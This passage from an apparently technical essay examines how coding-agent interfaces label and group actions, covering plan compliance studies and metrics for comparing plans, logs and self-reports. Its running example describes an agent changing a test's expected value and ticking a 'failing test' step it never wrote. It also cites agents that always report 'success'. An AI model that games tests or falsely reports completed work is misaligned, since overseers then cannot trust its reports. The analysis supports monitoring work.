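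The labelling model receives only part of the run. According to Qwen, both products cut each field of a tool call to 300 characters and add the first 200 characters of the agent's last message. Both use the same prompt to get a label like a commit subject line, in the past tense and with the most distinctive noun. Qwen Code then removes formatting from the label and limits it to 100 characters.

These limits keep the calls cheap, but they can make the label depend more on the agent's words than on its actions. Suppose the agent in the billing example had replaced a long passage of the test file in action 10, with the new expected value near the end. The labelling model might not receive that value, because it falls after the first 300 characters. A short message from the agent, such as "Updating the test to match the corrected format", would fit in full. The label could then match the agent's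 message but leave out the change to the expected value.

The labels may also not last. Qwen Code keeps them in its interface history but not in the saved recording of the chat, and Qwen reports that Claude Code generates new ones each session. A reader who returns to a run may therefore see different labels for the same actions. Anyone auditing a run should rely on the tool calls and use the labels only as an aid.

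### Independence from the agent's account

A second opinion about a run is most useful when it doesn't come from the agent. An inferred grouping's independence from the agent depends on what does the grouping and what it reads.

Grouping is least independent when the agent's own model does it in the same conversation, because the model can see its earlier plan and commentary and is likely to continue that account. A developer can improve on this by giving the model a fresh conversation and a restricted record. In Li and colleagues' work, GPT-5.6-sol both produces and segments the runs, but the segmentation prompt contains only the recorded observations and actions. The model therefore can't copy its earlier explanation, although it may still make the same assumptions about what a sequence of actions means.

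Lu and colleagues use a small model, trained from Llama 3.2, as the agent and GPT-4o to divide its runs into segments. GPT-4o also reads the "thought" that the agent writes before each action, and the agent's guesses can end up in the labels. In one published example, an agent that has to wash some clothes picks up a laundry basket and walks to the dining room. In its thought, the agent gives a tentative reason for the walk, "possibly to find the washing machine" or to transport the clothes. GPT-4o labels the segment "Grabbing the basket and moving toward the washing machine", so a reader who saw only the label would take the agent's guess for an observed fact.

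The same thing could happen with the altered test in the billing example. If the agent writes that the old expected value was wrong, a grouper that reads this may produce the label "Correct an outdated test". The interface now shows two statements that agree, one from the agent and one from the grouper, but both rest on the agent's claim. Agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

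strength of evidence = P(label agrees | claim true) / P(label agrees | claim false)

If the grouper repeats the agent's claim whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their agreement is almost no evidence for the claim. A reader who doesn't know what the grouper read may still take the agreement as confirmation.

A different model that sees only actions and results can't repeat a false explanation from the commentary. For action 10 it might write "Change the test's expected value and re-run", which is less informative about the reason but easier to check against the log. The agent's wording can still reach this model through text inside the actions, such as commit messages, code comments and new file names. A commit message that mentions "outdated tests" could influence the labels as easily as commentary would.

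Fixed rules rely least on the agent's own account. Graphectory's rules use the type of action, the file involved and the order of events, so nothing the agent writes in a message or comment can change a phase. The agent can still affect the result through its choice of commands and file names, such as by naming an ordinary program like a test. The rules also reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote them, as the misfiled dependency list shows. Such errors recur whenever the same situation arises, so a developer can find and correct them, whereas a model may divide two similar runs differently.

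A grouper that ignores the agent's commentary is more independent, but it will usually have less information about the agent's aims. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants the most plausible explanation of the run or a check on the agent's own explanation.

### Guessed purposes, hindsight and computation

Any label that names a purpose goes beyond the log, and even a plausible label can name an aim the agent never had. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) deliberately produce such labels in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, so that an agent can learn from a failed run. In their example, an agent in a simple grid world fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star on the way. A language model rewrites the run under the goal "Pick up the grey star" and supplies three steps for reaching it.

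The rewritten workflows often work as instructions. When the researchers gave an agent 40 of them, it reached the stated goal in 34 cases. But the rewritten goal is false as an account of the first run, in which the agent was trying to get the key. A grouper wouldn't change the steps as this method does, but it can make the same mistake about the goal by accident if it looks for a sensible purpose in a messy stretch of actions. Even if the agent could have pursued the goal in a label, or did achieve it, it may have been trying to do something else.

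Li and colleagues' prompt requires the model to justify each sub-goal from what the agent could observe when the segment began. This rule would stop the model from claiming that an agent opened a file to fix an error that it discovered only after reading the file. It can't rule out every wrong guess, because several aims may fit what the agent could observe at the start.

Later actions can also change where the boundaries between groups belong. When the billing agent runs the tests in action 5, the run looks like a check of the fix in action 4. It makes sense to place the run in a group called "Repair the environment" only after the tests fail and the agent takes two more actions. Similarly, the label "First fix" makes sense for action 4 only once there is a second fix. A live display can therefore regroup actions that the reader has already seen, or leave them in place and let some headings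 go out of date. Waiting until a stretch of work is clearly over avoids both problems but leaves the newest actions ungrouped, and these may be the ones a supervising user most needs to understand.

Graphectory's rules avoid this delay because they assign each action a phase using only that action and the ones before it. Liu and colleagues ran Graphectory's analysis while agents were working and reported an overhead below 10 milliseconds. Their monitor could warn the agent, for example that it might be stuck in localization, and could block it from submitting an unvalidated patch.

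Using a language model costs more, particularly if it rereads the whole log at every update. In a run of *n* actions with an update after each one, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + *n* entries, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For 59 actions, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's corpus, that is 1,770 entries. Updating after every tenth action and once at the end reduces it to 209, but leaves up to nine actions ungrouped between updates. Sending the model only the newest batch reduces the reading further, but the model can then no longer revise a boundary that later actions show to be wrong.

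## Plans that go out of date

An interface that takes its headings from the agent's own plan doesn't have to reread the log, but the agent usually writes the plan before it knows much about the task. Then a test fails for an unexpected reason, or the bug turns out to be in another file, and the agent departs from the plan. Even a plan that was reasonable when written may describe the work poorly twenty actions later.

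### Four histories behind one screen

Suppose a user looks at the billing-export run just after action 9. The display shows "Run the tests" in progress, but the agent's latest action is an edit to the date module. Any of these histories could lead to that screen:

- The agent changed course and didn't mention it. After two tests failed, it gave up on repairing the parser and began to rewrite the whole date module, which it had never announced.
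- The agent revised its plan openly, but in its commentary. It wrote that it would replace the parser with a standard library, and the interface takes its headings only from the task list.
- The agent is still following the plan but left the marks alone. It has gone back to "Fix the parser" without moving the in-progress mark. This is what happens in the example.
- The agent did move the mark back, and the interface failed to show the update.

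| What happened | What the records contain | What is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Silent change of course | No plan update, and actions that fit no declared step or a different approach to one | The plan |
| Open revision | A plan update with new steps, or a message that describes them | The earlier version of the plan |
| Marks left alone | No plan update, and actions that fit another declared step | The marks |
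| Display fault | A plan update that the screen doesn't reflect | The display |

A program can find a display fault by comparing the agent's update calls with what the interface shows. It can also detect an open revision if the agent made it in the task list. The other two histories are harder to tell apart because neither leaves an update in the log. Somebody has to judge whether the new edit to the date module still serves "Fix the parser", and careful readers may disagree.

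The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Prompting the agent to update its list could help if it changed its plan silently or neglected to mark items, but not if the display is broken. Only a silent change of plan gives the user much reason to ask what the agent is now trying to do.

### Updates that never reached the screen

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported the display fault. Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab* introduced to-do lists that the agent can update as it works. In October 2025 a user wrote on the company's forum, in *Plan mode does not finalize the to-do list*, that the agent had built a website from a plan but the list remained unticked. When the user asked the agent to finish the list, it replied that it had done so, but nothing changed on the screen. A staff member called this a known issue with to-do synchronisation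 and said several people had reported that week that items weren't updating in the interface or in the plan's file. The fault may therefore have been in how Cursor saved the updates as well as in how it displayed them.

The user who started *In plan mode, models cannot seem to update todo list properly* in November first assumed that the models couldn't remove unwanted steps. Partway through the report, the user realised that the models might be changing the list while the interface still showed the old one. Staff pursued that possibility and asked for details of the failed tool calls. The user couldn't tell from the screen alone which explanation was right, or what the agent would build if told to proceed.

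Cursor's staff acknowledged the fault several times, but no one reports a fix in these threads. In *Plan mode*, users reported that the problem persisted in version 2.0. In *Cursor does not use a to-do list*, staff replying about a version from late November were still investigating lists that did not always synchronise during a run. Cursor's release notes for version 2.2, *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*, list changes to plans but no fix for this fault.

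In *Plan Mode*, a thread from early 2026, staff mentioned a fix from late December, but it was for a different fault, in which plans had no to-do items. In February 2026, in *TODO items in the plan cannot be deleted*, they described the inability to remove an item fully as a known limitation. The same month, a user reported in *Can't toggle to-do staus within a plan* that a status set by hand reverted after two seconds, which staff thought was a new bug. A later release may have fixed the original fault, but Cursor had not announced that in any of these places. Forum reports come only from people who met the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how often an update went missing.

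### How closely agents follow a plan they are given

Measuring departures from a plan requires a definition of what counts as following it. Liu and colleagues defined this for the standard repair plan of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, and analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models. The agents were given their plans, so the results are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of plans that agents write themselves.

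The measure has three parts, each between 0 and 1. It uses the phase labels that a program assigns to the actions.

Phase compliance = planned phases that occur in the run / phases in the plan

Order compliance = longest series of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order / phases in the plan

Phase fidelity = phases in the plan / different phases in the plan and the run combined

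Overall compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

The last formula is a geometric mean, so a very low score on one part lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average.

One of the published runs navigates in steps 1 to 3, patches in step 4 and then submits. It contains two of the four planned phases, so its phase compliance is 0.5. Its order score is also 0.5, because the formula divides by all four planned phases even though the two that occurred were in the right order. If nothing else in the run counts as a phase, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

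In another run, the agent spends its first four steps writing and changing a test before it reads the relevant code. Navigation first occurs at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. The longest rising series in 5, 1, 8, 10 has three members (1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4. All four phases occur, and with no outside phases the overall score would be 0.91. Both agents failed to fix their bugs.

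Only the first occurrence of each phase counts towards the order score, so an agent can return to an earlier phase without losing points. This suits debugging, where an agent often returns to the code after a failed test. Fidelity depends on how many kinds of work fall outside the plan, not how much, so one dependency check lowers it as much as fifty would.

The formulas would also work on a declared plan if someone could match the actions to its steps. In the billing example, the agent first looks for the bug at action 1, fixes the parser at action 4 and runs the tests at action 5, but never writes a failing test. Phases and order therefore each score 3/4. If the environment repair, the altered test and the commit count together as one outside phase, fidelity is 4/5 and the overall score is 0.77. The score would have been the same if the agent had left the existing test alone, so it can't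 be used to detect that change.

Liu and colleagues ran the agents under eight settings. One used the standard plan and one had no plan. Two removed a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added work (running the project's existing tests at the start and end, or writing a summary before submission). Another put reproduction after patching, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps. The main experiments used 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

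The scores below come from the setting with reminders, where overall scores were close to those under the standard plan for three of the models and higher for DeepSeek-V3. In each cell, the first figure is for runs that fixed the bug and the second for runs that didn't.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
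| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Devstral-small went through nearly every phase in order but also did things the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models did little outside the plan but skipped parts of it. DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.00 on fidelity even in its unsuccessful runs, where it completed barely a quarter of the phases, because it did too little to have much chance of adding anything.

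Some of the departures from the plan look like breakdowns. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 instances, and when they added a summary, it did so in 413. Many of these runs ended early. A low score can therefore come from an agent that was unable to continue, and a reader who saw only its unfinished steps would have no reason to infer that it had changed its mind.

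Liu and colleagues added the reminders to keep the plan from losing influence during a long run. The reminders raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and improved success for all four models. They attribute this to agents drifting less into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated folders. A task list that the agent keeps rewriting might work the same way, but they didn't test that.

Compliance fell by 13% on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that models are less likely to have seen in training. The agents spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching, and the DeepSeek models especially often never reached validation. The researchers kept only the 31 of 266 Python tasks that at least one model could solve with the standard plan, because most of the others were not solved by any model. The fall could be larger on the excluded tasks, but these results don't measure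 that.

### How closely agents follow a plan they declare

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied plans that a model wrote for the task at hand. They used three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (simulated household chores), Mind2Web and WebArena (websites), and SWE-bench Verified. They repeated every experiment three times.

In the first condition, the agent worked without a plan and chose one action at a time. In the second, the model picked a style of planning, wrote a plan and received it as text while it worked. It still chose one action at a time, and nothing made it follow the plan. In the third, the scaffold passed the plan to a separate executor built for that style, and the executor controlled the order of the work.

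The researchers checked the second condition with a program. It removes plan steps that don't describe an action, then looks in the log for an action that matches each remaining step. The plan counts as kept only if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the declared order, though other actions can come between them. In one trace, the agent plans to carry two pillows to a sofa one after the other. It tries to pick up both, delivers the first and returns for the second. The extra actions don't count against the plan.

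The paper's figures for this condition don't all agree. The abstract gives 22–45% of runs on three benchmarks, but the results table goes down to 12.1%, for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified. For WebArena, the text gives 65.6–69.1% and explains the higher share by short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. The table gives 42.2–67.9% and average plans of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as on the other benchmarks. The table is the better guide because it reports each model separately, with the variation between repetitions. Its ranges across the three models are:

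| Benchmark | All plans kept | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

Longer plans do worse almost everywhere. The exception is the top figure for plans of 8 to 10 steps on SWE-bench Verified. That figure is 21.2%, but its standard deviation between repetitions is 12.1 points, so it may be noise.

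Part of the decline follows from the all-or-nothing scoring. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step in the planned order would fully follow 33% of five-step plans but only 13% of nine-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld is steeper than this, so length seems to add some difficulty of its own. Longer plans may also belong to harder tasks, and the agents had to finish within 24 steps.

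An agent fails the check whether it skips one of nine steps or all nine. The program compares the log with the plan as first written, so a sensible revision counts as a departure even if the agent explained it. People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two human readers didn't agree very often, and the program agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

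For these reasons, the shares are an upper estimate of how often a plan became useless to a reader. Still, it is fairly clear that if an agent writes its plan once and nothing makes it follow that plan, an interface that shows the plan as a record of completed work will often be wrong somewhere.

### Executors that enforce the plan

In the third condition, the model's choice of planning style determines the executor:

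- The predefined executor follows a complete plan without changing it.
- The sequential executor carries out one step, then revises the rest in light of the result.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- The search executor tries up to four alternative plans, each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge selects the best result.

Oota and colleagues didn't run their order check on these executors, because the scaffold's records show that it handed out the steps in order. The scaffold assigns work to a step based on which step it handed out, so an agent can still do unrelated work under that step.

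Enforcing the order of a plan's steps doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them. On ALFWorld, agents with a predefined plan completed all of it in 54.0–72.9% of tasks, and agents with a hierarchical plan in only 30.3–41.3%. The hierarchical plans were much longer, at 10 to 13 steps, and the step limit cut many of them short. Plan completion was 100% for agents with sequential plans, probably because the executor keeps rewriting the remaining steps to fit what has happened. That rate means the list was current throughout, but the final list may look little like the one the user first saw.

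To compare the executors fairly, the researchers also ran every one of them on every task, whatever style the model would have chosen. The share of tasks solved on two of the benchmarks was:

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan as text only | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
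| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 21.1% |

Oota and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek-V4's gain on ALFWorld, from 48.0% with a plan as text to 91.8% with search. Keeping the plan can't account for all of that gain, because the search executor also gets several attempts at each task. The hierarchical executor differs in another way, by changing how the work is divided. Three unplanned attempts with the same judge still scored lower than search on ALFWorld, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain either. The predefined executor is the closest to simply enforcing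 the plan. It helped Gemma-4-26B a great deal on both benchmarks, but with DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench Verified it did slightly worse than no plan.

### What a stale plan does to a time-bound grouping

Because binding by time never checks whether an action fits its heading, a stale plan still supplies a heading for everything.

If the agent in the run that Liu and colleagues scored at 3/4 on order had declared the four standard steps as its own plan and followed their order, it would have started with "Navigate to the relevant files" marked as the current step and moved the mark to "Reproduce the bug" at action 5. The interface would then have put four actions of writing and changing a test under navigation, and three actions of reading code under reproduction. Each group would have had a believable number of actions and ended with a tick, so a reader would have had to open both to discover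 that their contents were swapped.

Actions listed under a stale heading are harder to notice than an empty heading, such as "Write a failing test" in the billing example, because they only increase the count beside the stale heading. The step then appears to be taking longer than expected, which can also happen when a step is going well.

A plan that the agent revises openly can also mislead readers if the interface overwrites the old headings. Suppose the billing agent rewords step 3 from "Fix the parser" to "Replace the parser with a library" after action 8. If the interface just changes the label, action 4, an edit to the old parser, appears to be part of the replacement. Under the Agent Client Protocol, each update replaces the whole list, so the interface has to save the earlier versions itself. It can then show each action under the wording that was current when the agent took it,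 though this makes the display longer.

A developer can also show how many actions the agent has taken since it last changed the plan. In the billing example, the agent changed its marks before action 5 and not again until the end, so the count would have reached eight. A high count gives the reader a reason to open the group, but it doesn't prove that the plan is out of date, because a long, orderly step also produces one.

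### Whether leaving the plan is a fault

Calling a plan "stale" suggests that the agent should have followed it or corrected it. Whether the agent should have followed it depends on what plans are for, and people studying human action disagreed about that long before language models existed.

*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960) treated a plan as a process that controls the order in which a person carries out a series of operations, much as a program does for a computer. For example, a person hammering a nail checks whether it sticks out, strikes it if it does, and checks again. If plans work like this, an action that doesn't follow from the plan means that either the execution failed or a different plan was in control.

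The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued against this view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She held that people use a plan as a resource but work out their actions in response to their circumstances. In her example, a canoeist about to run a set of rapids may decide to keep left and pass between two rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current with trained skill. The plan is still useful because it puts the canoe in a good position to begin.

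Suchman also watched people use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and inferred the user's progress from the few things the machine could detect, such as an opened cover. It treated whatever it detected as a step in that plan, even when the user was doing something else, and the misunderstanding could go unnoticed for some time. Binding by time similarly assumes that what an agent does is part of its plan.

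Neither account fits language-model agents well, because a plan in the prompt influences their actions without dictating them. The evidence on whether agents do better when they follow the plan is also mixed. Under the standard plan, successful runs by Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more closely than unsuccessful ones (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032, where a small p means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). DeepSeek-V3 showed a difference in the same direction, but it was far from significant. GPT-5 mini's unsuccessful runs were, if anything, more compliant, since it followed the plan most closely on the hardest bugs. This makes it hard to conclude that compliance affected success for any of the four models.

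Liu and colleagues tested the plan's effect more directly by changing it. All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan, and generally fewer still with a plan that was missing a phase. So an instructed plan helps somewhat, even for models that follow it loosely. Yet each model also solved between 11 and 34 tasks without the plan that it had failed with it. Some of these were due to chance. When the models repeated tasks with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini's results varied on 96 of the 497 tasks and DeepSeek-R1's on 210. After allowing for this, the researchers still found between 4 and 16 such tasks per model. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write an incorrect test for the bug and then keep trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have known the answer from training.

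The agents sometimes had good reason to ignore an instruction. When the researchers reordered the plan so that reproducing the bug came after patching it, Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first. The reordered plan moderately reduced its success anyway, and might have reduced it more if the agent had followed it faithfully. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance is more useful as a signal for monitoring than as a target to maximise.

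Oota and colleagues' comparison of two executors bears on the same dispute. The predefined executor holds the agent to its original plan, while the sequential executor revises the plan after each step. Revising the plan did better with all three models on ALFWorld, where an agent can't know which cupboard holds the mug until it looks. On SWE-bench Verified, the fixed plan did better with two of the three. A model's ratings of the written plans' quality correlated only weakly with task success on ALFWorld (0.181 at most).

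Some plans also list alternatives, so the agent can't complete every step. In another of Oota and colleagues' traces, the plan gives two ways of finding a tomato, in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent opens the fridge and then takes the tomato from the countertop. A display that requires a tick beside every step will mark this sensible search as incomplete.

An agent that leaves its plan isn't necessarily at fault. In real coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between how much of a plan an agent abandoned and whether a person later corrected its work. Readers usually object to the outdated heading, which may still read "Run the tests" when the agent has gone back to the parser for a good reason. If the agent updates its list as it changes course, the headings stay accurate and the user can object to the new direction. Making the agent follow its original list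 would also keep the headings accurate, but the agent would solve fewer tasks of some kinds.

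## Plans and status marks that misdescribe the work

When an agent updates its list as it changes course, the headings stay accurate only if the updates are true. At the end of the billing-export run, the agent marked all four of its steps completed, including "Write a failing test", although it had never written one.

### Stale and unfaithful records

A plan is stale if the agent meant it at first but has since done something else, so a stale plan can be honest. A plan or status mark is *unfaithful* if, from the start, it doesn't reflect what guided the work or what happened in it.

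Status marks are easier to check than plans because "completed" refers to past work, which a reader can compare with the log up to that point. A plan describes future work, so a mismatch with the log may only mean that the plan went out of date. In the billing example, the agent may have meant to write a failing test, found the fault quickly and gone straight to the fix. The plan would then be out of date from action 4 onwards, and only the final tick would be unfaithful. But the log would be the same if the agent had listed the test because repair plans usually include one, and the item had never influenced its actions.

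### Mistakes, formalities and attempts to mislead

An agent can mark unfinished work as done by mistake, for example after misreading an output. In *Omni-Workspace* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that handle video, audio, images and text, the agent keeps a checklist of requirements that "reflects the model's assessment of progress, rather than verified completion". The scaffold adds the latest checklist to every later request to the model, so the agent continues working from any mistaken mark.

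An agent can also write a plan or status mark only because the scaffold requires one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an extreme case from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Agents there end a task by writing a status of success or failure to a database. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the result. Their marks were therefore no evidence of success, and Advani excluded both designs from the analysis for this reason. A plan such as "Understand the problem, make the change, test it" can be equally uninformative, because it would fit almost any bug and an agent could write it without using it.

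Finally, an agent can write something in order to mislead. *DecepEval* (2026), a deception benchmark, defines deception as an agent making false or misleading statements, or taking misleading actions, to misrepresent the situation in pursuit of its objectives. The statements or actions must conflict with either the information the agent had or the real state of its environment.

A log can help distinguish those two mismatches. Suppose an agent marks "Run the tests" as passed, but the tests fail. If the test command covered the wrong folder and returned "all passed", the agent had reason to mark the step as passed, and the most likely explanation is a mistake. If the output listed two failures, the agent marked the step as passed despite evidence to the contrary. The log can't show whether the agent overlooked the failures, marked the step out of routine or hoped that nobody would look.

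Comparing many logs can help a little in working out why an agent's status marks are false. A mark that never varies is probably a formality. If false marks become more common when the agent has something to gain from them, that suggests a purpose, so researchers vary the conditions of a test. A user with only one log can't make that comparison. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model label the causes of problems in real coding sessions. When an agent had misreported its own work, the model chose "cannot determine" about 48% of the time.

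### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich leave intention aside and measure how well an agent's writing matches its log. They use SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working in their own repositories. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. For each session the researchers take the stated plan, the log and the self-report, and reduce every entry to one of six types:

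| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| READ | Inspecting files or searching |
| WRITE | Creating or editing files |
| EXECUTE | Running commands, tests or builds |
| NETWORK | Fetching remote resources |
| ORCHESTRATE | Managing the task list or subagents |
| OTHER | Everything else |

A program assigns a type to each action based on the tool's name and the command, and to each planned step and claim based on words in its text. A session then consists of three sequences of types: the plan P, the log L and the report R.

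The measures compare these sequences through their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that occurs in both in the same order. Other items may come in between. The LCS of READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and READ, READ, EXECUTE is READ, EXECUTE, with a length of 2. Writing |P| for the number of items in P, the formulas are:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R refers to) / |L|

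Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if every planned step occurs in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none does. Omission is the share of the log that the report leaves out. Repair runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the report resembles the plan more closely than it resembles the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a configuration file, change a program and run the tests, but only reads two files. It then reports doing all three. Divergence is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Omission is 0.5, because the claim about reading matches one of the two actions. Repair is 3/3 − 1/3, or 0.67, because the report contains the whole plan but only one type of action that occurs in the log.

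The researchers also measured how much of the log a reader could recover from the self-report alone. They gave the report to a model, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and scored the list against the log with F1, the overlap measure they had used to compare task lists with prose plans.

### What the study found

Each measure needs different records, so the number of sessions varies.

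| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recovery of the log (F1) | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

In a typical session, about a third of the planned steps were missing from the log or out of order. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps on average. That figure is probably too low because the researchers define abandonment by action type, so an agent that planned to write a test but edited some other file hasn't abandoned a step. Errors in extracting plans from prose may raise the figure, because a step that the extraction model wrongly listed can count as abandoned.

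Divergence didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). The researchers interpreted this as evidence that there is no link. The interval rules out a large effect, but it is compatible with an increase of about a third in the odds of a later correction. Developers also change lines for reasons unrelated to the plan, which would make a modest link hard to find.

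The self-reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. The figure is low partly because the researchers match each claim to at most one action, so a claim such as "updated all the callers" gets credit for a single edit. A report with four claims, the median, can refer to at most four actions, which is under 7% of the median session's 59 actions even if every claim is true. The figure therefore shows how short the reports are, but a report could score badly on omission and still mention everything a reviewer needs.

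According to the abstract, omission is independent of later correction, but in the paper's regression it was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's lines (interval 0.6 to 2.5 points). That difference is too small for a reader to use as a warning.

The F1 of 0.202 for recovering the log has a similar ceiling. Against a log of 59 actions, an entirely correct four-item list would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. The researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a person would guess that an agent which fixed a bug had also read some files. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) instead poses questions about the state of the task at several points in a run, and compares which can be answered from the report and which from the execution record. This is closer to what a reader wants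 to know than a count of action types.

The repair results bear most directly on declared groupings. The repair score is positive when a report resembles the plan more than the log. Reports generally didn't, as the median score was zero and only 38.7% of sessions had a positive one. But repair rose with divergence. The regression predicted a repair score 0.771 higher at a divergence of 1 than at 0, and the rank correlation was 0.548. The median report was closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, while reports from the sessions with the greatest divergence were closer to the abandoned plan.

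Some of this relationship may come from the formulas, because both scores depend on the log. A log with few types of action will match any other sequence poorly, which raises divergence and tends to raise repair too. When the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, the coefficient fell only to 0.731, but controlling for length doesn't remove the effect of a log's variety. Pairing reports with plans from unrelated sessions would show how much of the relationship the formulas alone produce.

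If the finding holds, an agent's report is most likely to echo its plan when the agent has departed from that plan. Where an interface displays the plan's steps as headings with the report beside them, a reader may take agreement between the two as confirmation that the agent followed the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say this doesn't show an intention to mislead. Models may have learned to write coherent accounts, or may summarise a long run by starting from its plan.

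The researchers acknowledge several limits. All the sessions involve coding, and 82.9% come from one scaffold, Claude Code. The results on divergence and repair cover only sessions where the researchers could recover a plan the agent stated, and those sessions may differ from the rest. The researchers also combined steps from task lists with steps from prose, so the same piece of work can appear twice in the combined plan. They didn't test whether one kind of plan diverges from the log more than the other.

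### Why the billing example scores as a perfect match

The six action types are coarse, and the billing-export run shows what they can hide. Its plan becomes READ (find the bug), WRITE (write a failing test), WRITE (fix the parser), EXECUTE (run the tests). The 12 actions in its log become:

READ, READ, READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, WRITE, EXECUTE, EXECUTE, WRITE, WRITE, EXECUTE, EXECUTE

The planned sequence occurs in this log, for example in actions 1, 4, 6 and 7. The LCS length is 4, so divergence is 1 − 4/4 = 0. By this measure the agent followed its plan exactly, although it never wrote the failing test. That match pairs the planned new test with the edit to the parser, the planned parser fix with the edit to the dependency list, and the planned test run with installing packages.

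Repair would not detect the problem either. If the agent reported that it had found the bug, written a failing test, fixed the parser and run the tests, its report would list the same steps in the same order as its plan. Both sequences fit inside the log, so repair would be 1 − 1 = 0.

Long logs make such accidental matches likely. If every action in a 59-action log were equally likely to be any of the six types, the steps of a six-step plan would appear in the right order about 94% of the time, even if the plan was written for a different task. Real logs are less evenly mixed, so a plan that includes a rare type such as NETWORK will match less often, and a plan of reads, edits and commands may match more often. Low divergence is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed its plan. High divergence in a long log is more informative, because a match by chance was likely.

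Finer types would reveal the missing test. If WRITE were split into adding a test and editing other files, the plan's second step would have no counterpart in the log, and divergence would be 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. But finer types need rules suited to one kind of work, and those rules must also recognise each type in a plan's loose wording. "Make sure the dates are right" could be a WRITE or an EXECUTE, and a program will make more errors choosing between a dozen types than between six.

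### Ticks without a verifying action

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked 99 claims by hand, looking in each session's log for an action that supported the claim. They print five, of which these four show the contrast:

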